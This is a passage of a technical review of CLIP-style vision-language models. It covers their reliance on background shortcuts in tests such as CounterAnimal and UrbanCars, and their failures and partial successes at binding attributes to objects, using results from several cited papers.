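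Palepu and Beam trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), on labels for the conditions. They also trained a CLIP model on the reports, using the same network as its image encoder. In the adversarial test, a condition's symbol appeared only on X-rays of patients without that condition. They then fine-tuned both models on about 2,200 unmarked X-rays from another collection and tested them again.

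The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and always ranking them the wrong way round scores 0.

| Model trained on marked X-rays | Unmarked test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, before fine-tuning | 0.872 | 0.001 |
| CLIP, before fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 0.686 | 0.165 |
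| CNN, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.012 |
| CLIP, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.648 |

CLIP had also learned the shortcut, but fine-tuning reduced its reliance on the symbols much more than it reduced the CNN's. CLIP still ranked about 35% of pairs incorrectly in the adversarial test, and Palepu and Beam describe it as failing almost half the time. A CLIP model that had never trained on marked X-rays scored 0.819 on the same test after fine-tuning.

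The comparison after fine-tuning may favour CLIP because it received a new final layer, while the CNN kept one that had already learned to use the symbols. The experiment also doesn't test web-scale pretraining. It used about 228,000 X-rays and an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet. The X-ray reports never mentioned the symbols, whereas web captions often mention the snow around a polar bear.

It is well established that CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers on natural variants, although the size of the difference depends on the reference test. There is good evidence that the variety of web images causes this difference. Training images similar to the test images explain much of CLIP's advantage on sketches and paintings, but not on photographic variants such as ObjectNet. The weakest of the four premises is that the variants measure reliance on shortcuts, because they also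 test unfamiliar kinds of image and mostly target the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that web-scale pretraining made models more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image, and probably less dependent on some of the shortcuts that ImageNet classifiers use.

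## The evidence that the shortcuts changed

Shortcuts that CLIP learned from web captions should be easiest to find in photographs that CLIP gets wrong. Wang and colleagues collected such photographs in CounterAnimal, the source of the polar bear photographs on snow and grass. ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy on its harder photographs than most CLIP models did, the opposite of the ranking on the ImageNet variants. Some of this reversal is due to how Wang and colleagues chose the photographs.

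### Building CounterAnimal

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife. Wang and colleagues searched it for animals that are ImageNet classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed pictures that were damaged, showed the wrong animal or several kinds of animal, or had most of the animal hidden. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass and sky.

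Next, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M classified the photographs, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. For each animal, photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy became the easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became the hard group. Wang and colleagues kept only the 45 animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, leaving 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For example, the model correctly classified 87.8% of vultures photographed against the sky but only 41.8% of those in trees.

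The table shows how other models did on the same two groups. Each figure is an average over the 45 animals.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M (chose the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's image-text pairs | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
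| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-H/14 at high resolution | DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M lost about twice as many points as the ViT-B/16 model trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP models trained on carefully filtered web data (DataComp and DFN) came much closer to the ImageNet classifiers. The best of them lost 6.6 points, fewer than any of the 15 ImageNet classifiers in the study, though it was a large model that takes high-resolution images.

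### The effect of choosing photographs with CLIP

Wang and colleagues object that the ImageNet variants target the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, but CounterAnimal similarly targets the weaknesses of CLIP. Taking each animal's worst background also picks up chance errors by the model that classified the photographs, which other models won't repeat. The same concern applies to LANCE, whose CLIP-selected edits also hurt CLIP more than ResNet-50.

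Their main reply is that other CLIP models show the drop too. Among models with the same ViT-B/32 architecture, the drop was 24.2 points for one trained on LAION-2B and 23.5 for OpenAI's. About 6 or 7 of the original 30 points therefore seem specific to the model that chose the groups, but the rest exceeds the ImageNet classifier's 15.5. The pattern doesn't hold for every animal. A ViT-B/16 trained on the same LAION-400M data recognised 85.0% of beavers in the hard group and 75.7% in the easy one. The drop for the model that chose the groups also fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with OpenAI's 80 templates.

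The ImageNet classifiers had another advantage, because all 45 animals are ImageNet classes. A classifier was trained on roughly 1,300 labelled photographs of each animal, while CLIP has to learn a name like "bulbul" from whatever captions mention it. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognised only 18.9% of bulbuls and 5.6% of echidnas in the easy groups. A model that has barely learned to recognise an animal can use little except the setting to identify it.

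Comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs removes some of this advantage. Wang and colleagues did this by fitting a separate trend line to each kind of model, as in effective robustness analysis, and the ImageNet classifiers still did better. They also repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of CLIP, producing a second set, CounterAnimal-I. The table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers of similar easy accuracy and gives their easy and hard accuracy on both sets.

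| CLIP model / ImageNet classifier | CounterAnimal: CLIP | CounterAnimal: classifier | CounterAnimal-I: CLIP | CounterAnimal-I: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B / ViT-B/16 | 85.0% → 70.6% | 85.0% → 75.0% | 83.4% → 68.8% | 85.1% → 66.6% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B / ViT-B/32 | 80.4% → 64.2% | 79.8% → 64.4% | 79.3% → 63.1% | 78.3% → 55.4% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI / VGG-11 | 73.1% → 56.6% | 73.4% → 56.1% | 73.5% → 56.6% | 73.8% → 46.7% |
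| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M / VGG-11 | 73.1% → 52.2% | 73.4% → 56.1% | 73.7% → 53.2% | 73.8% → 46.7% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B / ConvNeXt-B | 89.3% → 79.9% | 88.6% → 80.5% | 88.9% → 77.1% | 88.9% → 74.5% |

On CounterAnimal's hard photographs, these CLIP models score from about level with the ImageNet classifiers to 4 points below them. On CounterAnimal-I, they score 2 to 10 points higher than the classifiers. Each kind of model does relatively worse on the test built from its own errors, so CounterAnimal doesn't establish that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than the classifiers do. This reversal would be expected if the two kinds of model had learned partly different shortcuts. But models with similar training may also share difficulties unrelated to backgrounds, which would produce the same reversal.

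Wang and colleagues list the chosen backgrounds for nine animals in both sets. The easy background is the same for eight of them, while the hard one differs for seven. For ostriches, the easy background is bare ground for both models, but the hard one is water for CLIP and rocks for ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues take these lists as a sign of very different shortcuts, but the lists are at least as consistent with a shared preference for familiar settings and different weaknesses in unfamiliar ones.

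### How much of the drop comes from backgrounds

A vulture in a tree may be harder to recognise than one in the sky because branches cover it or its wings are folded. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the backgrounds from CounterAnimal. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, then put the animal on plain grey and cropped the picture around it. If backgrounds caused the whole difference between the groups, removing them should have eliminated it.

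Removing the background cut the gap for CLIP ViT-L/14 from 15.0 points to 8.5, so backgrounds explain at most about half of it by this measure. The program used the correct answer to decide which outlined object was the animal, which could have distorted the result, but a version that didn't use the answer left a similar gap of 8.8. For two models trained on filtered data, a ViT-L/14 on DataComp and a ViT-H/14 on DFN-5B, removing the background made almost no difference to gaps of about 10 and 6 points. Much of the drop on CounterAnimal therefore seems to come from other factors, such as the animals' poses and visibility. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that background-driven errors were about equally common in both groups.

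The part that comes from backgrounds probably reflects the training data. For 44 of the animals, Wang and colleagues looked up the 100 images that best matched the animal's name in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images, and counted the backgrounds in the usable photographs. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Arctic foxes were among the exceptions, appearing slightly more often on grass, their hard background. The shortcut may not be specific to web data, since polar bears presumably stand on snow in most ImageNet photographs too.

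Two generative models from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, also did worse on the hard photographs. Wang and colleagues gave them 20 candidate names per animal instead of 1,000, and counted the name to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy photographs to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. The paper's main comparison mistakenly sets these results beside CLIP's results with 1,000 names. With 20 names, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model fell from 86.4% to 72.1%. CLIP lost more percentage points than LLaVA-1.5, but only a sixth of its accuracy on the easy photographs, while LLaVA-1.5 lost a quarter. The generative models' smaller drops in points are therefore poor evidence that adding a language model reduces reliance on backgrounds.

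### Whether contrastive training encourages shortcuts

Wang and colleagues also proved that a simplified contrastive model learns a shortcut when the background predicts the label almost perfectly. In their setting, each image-text pair has a label y, either 1 or −1, and two hidden features that determine both the image and the text. The invariant feature stands for the animal and depends on y. The spurious feature stands for the background and depends on a second value a, which equals y with probability $p_{spu}$ and −y otherwise:

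$$z_{inv}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_{inv}\,y,\ \sigma_{inv}^2),\qquad z_{spu}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_{spu}\,a,\ \sigma_{spu}^2)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Both encoders are linear, meaning they only multiply their input by a matrix, and the loss is a linear version of CLIP's.

The theorem assumes that $p_{spu}$ is close to 1, that the background varies less than the animal ($\sigma_{spu}<\sigma_{inv}$), and that the background gives a strong signal:

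$$\mu_{spu}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_{inv}^2+2}{2}\ \ge\ \mu_{inv}=1$$

With enough training pairs, the error rate on images whose background points to the wrong label is then very likely to be at least $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, apart from a term that shrinks towards zero, where

$$\kappa=\frac{v+2-b}{\sqrt{v(1+v)^2+\sigma_{spu}^2(b-1)^2}},\qquad v=\sigma_{inv}^2,\quad b=2\mu_{spu}\,p_{spu}$$

and Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below κ. Suppose $\sigma_{inv}=1$, $\sigma_{spu}=0.5$, $\mu_{spu}=2$ and $p_{spu}$ is practically 1. Then κ is −1/2.5 = −0.4, and the model misclassifies at least 66% of these images. A matching bound puts its accuracy on images with the usual background at about 98% or more.

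The assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to CLIP. Snow may predict polar bears almost perfectly on the web, but the theorem doesn't cover weak correlations like the one for king snakes, which appeared on earth 24 times and on grass 21 times in the LAION-5B search. It also doesn't cover nonlinear networks or captions that describe anything beyond the two features. Most importantly, it doesn't include a comparison with training on labels, which could fail just as badly under the same conditions.

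Wang and colleagues made that comparison in an experiment called ColoredCOCO, which places nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. Each kind of object is assigned a colour, which is the background in 80% of its training images. In the shifted test, the objects appear on colours assigned to other objects. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on the training images in three ways: with captions that name only the object, with captions that also name the background colour, and with labels.

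| Training | ResNet-50: usual colours | ResNet-50: shifted | ViT-B/16: usual colours | ViT-B/16: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Captions naming the object | 95.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Captions naming object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Labels | 94.4% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing would give about 11%, so most of the fine-tuned models had learned to name the object from the colour. Training with captions did not consistently prevent this. The ViT-B/16 did better with object-only captions than with labels, but the ResNet-50 did worse. Naming the colour in the captions made both models worse. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that detailed captions weaken shortcuts, although the added detail described only the background. Another experiment, with coloured digits, replaced the text encoder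 with a perfect code for the digit and the colour. Contrastive and label training again gave similar results.

These experiments suggest that the contrastive loss neither prevents shortcuts nor makes them much worse, which fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images. The colours hardly affected the zero-shot models, because these models had not learned from web data to link those colours with those objects.

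### Two shortcuts at once

CounterAnimal tests only backgrounds. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 publicly available contrastive models on CelebA and UrbanCars. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and 24 training datasets are represented among them. None of the models is an ImageNet classifier, so the study compares web-trained models only with one another.

In CelebA, where gender is the possible shortcut for hair colour, blond men are the rarest group and usually have the lowest accuracy. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars even when the background, the companion object or both are typical of the other class. Sarridis and colleagues described the cars by type ("compact", "sports" and "sedan", or "truck", "jeep" and "pickup"), because the words "urban" and "country" would also describe the backgrounds.

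Two misleading cues can hurt performance far more together than separately. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 was trained on UrbanCars pictures in which the background and companion object usually matched the car. It lost 8.3 points when only the background conflicted with the car, 10.1 when only the companion object did, and 61.4 when both did. The 194 models had no such training on UrbanCars, so any reliance they show on these cues comes from pretraining.

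The next table shows how closely three properties of the models track their performance. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patch width | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |

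Larger models tend to be newer and to have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results were mixed, with 12 gains and 13 losses, and some of the changes were large. For example, three SigLIP2 models of increasing size scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%. It is therefore safer to conclude that size has no dependable effect on UrbanCars accuracy than that it lowers it.

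Patch width had a clearer effect. In seven matched comparisons, increasing it from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points, perhaps because larger patches mix more of the car with its surroundings. The same change raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 1.6 points.

### Why the two studies disagree about size and data

Larger models did better on CounterAnimal but larger datasets barely helped, which is nearly the opposite of the result on UrbanCars. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the drop on CounterAnimal was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the larger ViT-bigG/14. Moving ViT-B/16 from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs, reduced the drop by only a point.

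Much of the difference between findings on model size comes from which cues conflict with the object. When Sarridis and colleagues split UrbanCars into subgroups, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where the background and companion object both matched the car, and 0.49 where only the background conflicted. It fell to 0.25 where only the companion object conflicted and to 0.16 where both did. CounterAnimal varies only the background, and larger models also tend to do better on UrbanCars when only the background conflicts. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps until several cues are misleading.

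Results on CounterAnimal may also exaggerate the benefit of model size, since more accurate models usually lose fewer percentage points. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, the drop between the easy and hard groups nearly halves in percentage points, but on the logit scale used for effective robustness it shrinks only from 0.88 to 0.75. That is still some benefit, and Dreyer and colleagues likewise found that larger versions of CLIP were better at ranking true examples of a class above misleading images.

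The disagreement over data comes mostly from the range of dataset sizes. Wang and colleagues compared datasets of at least 400 million pairs, while Sarridis and colleagues included some with only 13 million. Models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection available in several sizes, show where the gains occur:

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|
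| 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Models trained on the smallest set recognise almost nothing, so their poor result on UrbanCars is weak evidence about shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy stopped rising beyond a billion pairs, even though ImageNet accuracy kept improving. ViT-B/16 also gained less than a point on UrbanCars from the move to LAION-2B, and its gain on CounterAnimal was similarly small. But ViT-B/32 gained 14 points on UrbanCars, so more data can still help some models.

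All the worst-group figures depend on how the tester words the classes. With 80 prompt templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the names of specific car models, grouped into city and country cars, CLIP ViT-L/14 reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%. OpenAI's models averaged 48.7% with Sarridis and colleagues' six car types. On Waterbirds, the same approach with bird species names gave ViT-L/14 83.6%, while Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured 27.6% with the broad names "waterbird" and "landbird". The surroundings apparently influence the answer more when class names are vague.

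### Filtered training data

Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they class as unfiltered. They attribute this 25-point difference to curation alone, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of filtering. The two groups of models also differ in architecture, and DFNDR-2B adds a step called dataset reinforcement to the filtering. Models trained on DFN-2B, which lacks that step, averaged 62.8%, about the same as models trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B (62.2%). Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered selection from CommonPool, scored 62.0%, the same as models trained on unfiltered CommonPool data of the same size.

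CounterAnimal provides better evidence, because it allows comparisons between models with the same architecture. ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B, 10.2 on DFN-2B and 9.4 on DataComp-1B. Removing the backgrounds hardly changed the DataComp model's gap, so filtering may have eliminated most of its reliance on backgrounds in these photographs. Agarwal and colleagues' results on edited backgrounds were more mixed, so this may not hold for other objects and settings.

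Filtering can also strengthen associations. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models for links between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant things. For an image or text with embedding w, they took its average similarity to a set A of pleasant items minus its average similarity to a set B of unpleasant ones, written s(w). The bias between two groups X and Y is then

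$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

The training dataset predicted this bias better than architecture or model size did. Models trained on datasets filtered by a neural network tended to show more of it, with an effect size about 0.6 above the baseline. If these filters favour typical pictures, as CLIP filters do, they may reinforce typical associations. Ghate and colleagues measured distances between embeddings rather than wrong answers, so their result doesn't contradict the gains on CounterAnimal. A dataset that strengthens CLIP's associations about people can also make it better at recognising a polar bear on grass.

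## Attribute binding tested with swapped attributes

Attribute binding is the ability to assign each attribute to the right object. A model that fails at this may recognise both objects in a picture and still confuse their attributes, for example by accepting "a blue cube and a red sphere" as a description of a red cube and a blue sphere. The standard ImageNet test doesn't require attribute binding, because each photograph has a single label, but many web captions describe several objects.

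Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, define binding in a way that separates it from simpler kinds of recognition. Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere. A model recognises the colours if it scores "red" and "blue" above every other colour, and the shapes if it scores "cube" and "sphere" above every other shape. To bind them, it must also score every coloured shape in the picture above every coloured shape that is absent:

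$$\min_{o \in O(s)} \mathrm{sim}(s, o) \; > \; \max_{o' \notin O(s)} \mathrm{sim}(s, o')$$

Here O(s) is the set of coloured shapes in scene s. "Blue cube" is hard to rule out because the picture contains something blue and also a cube. A model that only listed the colours and shapes it detected could not do so. Testers therefore swap the attributes of two objects, which changes the correct description but leaves that list the same.

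### The two-by-two test

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues introduced the usual form of this test in *Winoground* (2022). Each example has two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, and each describes only one of the images. A contrastive model produces four similarity scores, as in this invented example:

| | "a red cube and a blue sphere" | "a blue cube and a red sphere" |
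|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (red cube, blue sphere) | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Image 2 (blue cube, red sphere) | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of image i with caption j. Winoground has three measures:

- The text score counts examples in which the model picks the right caption for both images ($s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$).
- The image score counts those in which it picks the right image for both captions ($s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$).
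- The group score counts those in which it does both.

The invented model passes the text test because 0.30 is higher than 0.29 and 0.28 is higher than 0.27. It fails the image test because the second caption scores 0.29 with image 1 and 0.28 with image 2. It therefore fails the group test too.

A model with random scores would pass each of the text and image tests 25% of the time. To pass the group test, the two correct pairings must have the two highest scores of the four. There are six possible top pairs, so the chance level is 16.7%. A generative model that answers questions makes four separate choices between two options, so random guessing would get all four right 6.25% of the time.

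*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score may be too strict. In the example, image 1 scores higher than image 2 with both captions, perhaps because it is clearer, and this hides that each image fits its own caption better than the other caption. The paper instead compares the two possible ways of pairing images with captions, and counts the example as correct if $s_{11}+s_{22} > s_{12}+s_{21}$. The invented model passes, by 0.58 to 0.56. This matching score has a chance level of 50%, and it makes the task somewhat easier by assuming that each caption belongs to exactly one image.

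### Results on swapped colours

Winoground's captions differ in many ways besides attributes. In *ColorSwap*, Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues (2024) used the same design for colours alone. Each of their 1,000 examples contains an image, its caption and a colour-swapped version of both. They wrote some captions by hand and produced others with templates or language models, then used image generators to make several pictures for each caption.

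The generators often mixed up the colours themselves, so people had to check the results. Annotators chose the picture that best fitted each caption and discarded the whole set if none fitted. They could also choose a picture generated from the swapped caption, since a generator sometimes produced the right image from the wrong caption. They then rewrote the template captions in more natural language. The researchers set aside 300 examples for testing.

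| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score | Chance (group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 35.7% | 14.7% | 11.7% | 16.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.7% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 16.7% |
| BLIP, separate embeddings | 75.7% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 16.7% |
| BLIP, joint scoring | 94.7% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 69.7% | 54.3% | 42.0% | 6.25% |
| GPT-4V | 91.3% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 6.25% |

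CLIP's group score was 99.7% when Burapacheep and colleagues replaced the colour-swapped pair with a randomly chosen one, so its poor result doesn't come from the use of generated images. CLIP recognised the objects and colours in the pictures almost perfectly and failed only when both pictures combined the same objects and colours differently.

BLIP, an image-text model, can score an image and a caption by comparing their separate embeddings, as CLIP does, or by processing the two together. Joint scoring raised its group score by 36 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from reducing each input to a single vector before comparing them. But BLIP did fairly well even with separate embeddings, so a model that uses them can do better than CLIP.

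Some contrastive models do better on the matching score. On ColorSwap, SigLIP has a group score of 30.3% but a matching score of 88%, well above the 50% expected by chance, so it often detects which colour goes with which object. Its low group score must come largely from images that score too high or too low with both captions. On Winoground, SigLIP's matching score is only 67%.

### The bag-of-words claim

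Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues introduced the ARO benchmark (attribution, relation and order) in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). It tests only whether a model chooses the right caption for a photograph. In one part, the wrong caption swaps the attributes of two objects. In another, it swaps the two sides of a relation, so that "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP ViT-B/32 chooses the right caption 63% of the time in both parts, compared with 50% for guessing. ARO also includes captions with shuffled words, but a model can reject many of those from the text alone because they are ungrammatical.

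Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that models like CLIP treat a caption as a bag of words, ignoring word order. This explains why CLIP does better when a wrong caption introduces a new word than when it only rearranges the existing ones. On SugarCrepe, a later benchmark with more natural wrong captions, CLIP scores 80% on captions that replace a word and 62% on captions that swap two.

If a text encoder ignored word order completely, no image encoder could make up for it. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, shows this in one line. Let i be the image's embedding, t that of the correct caption and t′ that of the swapped one. The model chooses correctly when the margin

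$$M = i \cdot (t - t')$$

is positive. If t and t′ are identical, M is zero for every image. The encoder can't avoid this by treating every change of order as a change of meaning, because "a blue sphere and a red cube" has the same words in a different order and still describes the original picture. It has to take account of the grammar.

CLIP's text encoder slightly separates captions with swapped attributes. For ViT-B/32, Lo measured an average distance of 0.237 between their embeddings, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97. CLIP is therefore not literally a bag-of-words model. The remaining possibilities are that the embeddings contain too little information about binding, or that the image and text embeddings encode it differently.

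### Finding the binding information

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested these possibilities with rendered scenes of two objects. They first confirmed the failure by having CLIP choose between the correct caption and the swapped one. CLIP scored 0.56 on CLEVR, which shows simple coloured shapes, and 0.50 on PUG:SPARE, which shows animals.

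They then examined the image and text embeddings separately. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a linear probe for each kind of object. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict the object's attribute from CLIP's embedding of the scene. The probe for cubes should predict "red" for a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere. The probes had an accuracy of 0.96 on CLEVR and 0.95 on PUG:SPARE with image embeddings, and 1.00 on both with text embeddings.

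Guessing among the eight attributes would give an accuracy of only 0.12, but that baseline is too low, because a probe that detected which two colours were present, but not which object had which, could still be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes reached 0.66 on those image embeddings and 0.85 on the text embeddings. Even an untrained network preserves some of the information. In similar experiments by Uselis and colleagues, probes identified objects with an accuracy of 0.71 from an untrained network's image embeddings and 0.96 from CLIP's. CLIP's embeddings contain more binding information than any of these controls, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with guessing suggests.

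Another test is a search task, in which the picture contains many green spheres and red cubes and the question is whether it also contains one red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so knowing which colours and shapes are present isn't enough to answer. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings answered correctly more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture, while zero-shot CLIP, which had to match the picture with captions, stayed at chance. When the probes had to name the attribute of a particular object, their accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many.

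The last step was to make the two kinds of embedding agree. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text embedding by a matrix A before comparing it with the image embedding:

$$\mathrm{score} = i \cdot (A\,t)$$

They trained only A, using swapped captions as extra wrong answers. The table compares the result with CLIP models that they or others fine-tuned in full on swapped captions. For the two benchmarks of real photographs, the training images came from COCO.

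| Test | CLIP | CLIP with the linear map | CLIP, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| ARO, attributes | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| ARO, relations | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SugarCrepe, exchanged words | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A linear map can't add information that the embeddings lack, so on the rendered scenes the failure must come mostly from a mismatch between image and text embeddings. The probes support this. On CLEVR, the weights of the image probes and text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20, so the two encoders represent "the cube is red" in quite different directions. Multiplying by A raised the similarity to 0.75.

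On real photographs, the map improved performance at choosing between swapped attributes by only 6 points. Full fine-tuning did little better, so the photographs, the captions or the encoders may be what limits improvement. The map slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary image classification.

### The proof that binding is impossible

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They claim to prove that no embedding space like CLIP's can represent both the contents of a picture and the binding of attributes, however well one trains it. Write $i(x_a)$ for the embedding of an image of object x with attribute a, and $t(a)$ for the embedding of the attribute's name. All embeddings have length one. An ideal space would have to meet four conditions:

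1. **Contents.** An image matches the names of the objects in it better than the names of absent objects. Two images of the same kind of object with different attributes are more alike than images of different kinds of object.
2. **Binding.** An object's embedding changes with its attribute, and it matches the attribute's name better when the object has that attribute. Exchanging the attributes of two objects also changes the embedding of the scene, so that $i(x_a, y_b)\cdot i(x_b, y_a) < 1$.
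3. **Position.** The embedding reflects where objects are and how they are arranged.
4. **Negation.** "Not a cube" is far from "a cube" and from pictures of cubes.

The claim is that a space that meets the first condition can't meet any of the others. For binding, the argument has two steps. Kang and colleagues first derive that the best embedding for a picture of two objects is the sum of the embeddings of each object alone, rescaled to length one. They then write an object with an attribute as

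$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$$

where δ is a small number and p sets the strength of the attribute. If q is the strength of attribute b, and neither attribute is more typical of one object than of the other, adding the two objects gives

$$i(x_a, y_b) \;\propto\; (1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)$$

Exchanging a and b leaves this sum unchanged. The two pictures would therefore have the same embedding, and no caption could tell them apart.

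The proof depends on its second step, which assumes that an attribute adds the same vector to every object that has it. This doesn't follow from the four conditions. Kang and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" and report that adding random noise to the vectors hardly changes the result. But the part of an embedding that represents a particular combination, such as a red cube, may not be random.

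A small invented example shows the difference. Let the vectors for red and cube both be (1, 1), and those for blue and sphere both be (1, −1). The four vectors add up to (4, 0) whether a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere or a blue cube and a red sphere. The two pictures get different embeddings if we also multiply each object's colour and shape vectors, number by number, and add the products to the sum. The red cube and the blue sphere each contribute (1, 1), so the first picture becomes (6, 2). The blue cube and the red sphere each contribute (1, −1), so the second becomes (6, −2). These embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so if captions had embeddings of the same form, each picture would score 1 with its own caption and 0.8 with the swapped one.

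Lo proves more generally that embeddings can satisfy a restated version of the conditions on contents and binding whenever a scene has at most half as many objects as the embedding has dimensions. For a 512-dimensional CLIP model, that covers scenes of up to 256 objects. Lo leaves out the requirement that images of the same kind of object stay close together, and suggests that this requirement might conflict with recognising every possible set of objects. Both requirements belong to Kang and colleagues' first condition, so such a conflict would be a different obstacle.

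CLIP's embeddings fit the first step of the proof but not the second. Uselis and colleagues found that a sum of two object vectors accounts for 75% to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings of two-object scenes. After they subtracted the average vector for each attribute, probes still identified the objects with 0.85 accuracy. The remainder therefore contained information about specific combinations of attributes, which the proof assumes is absent.

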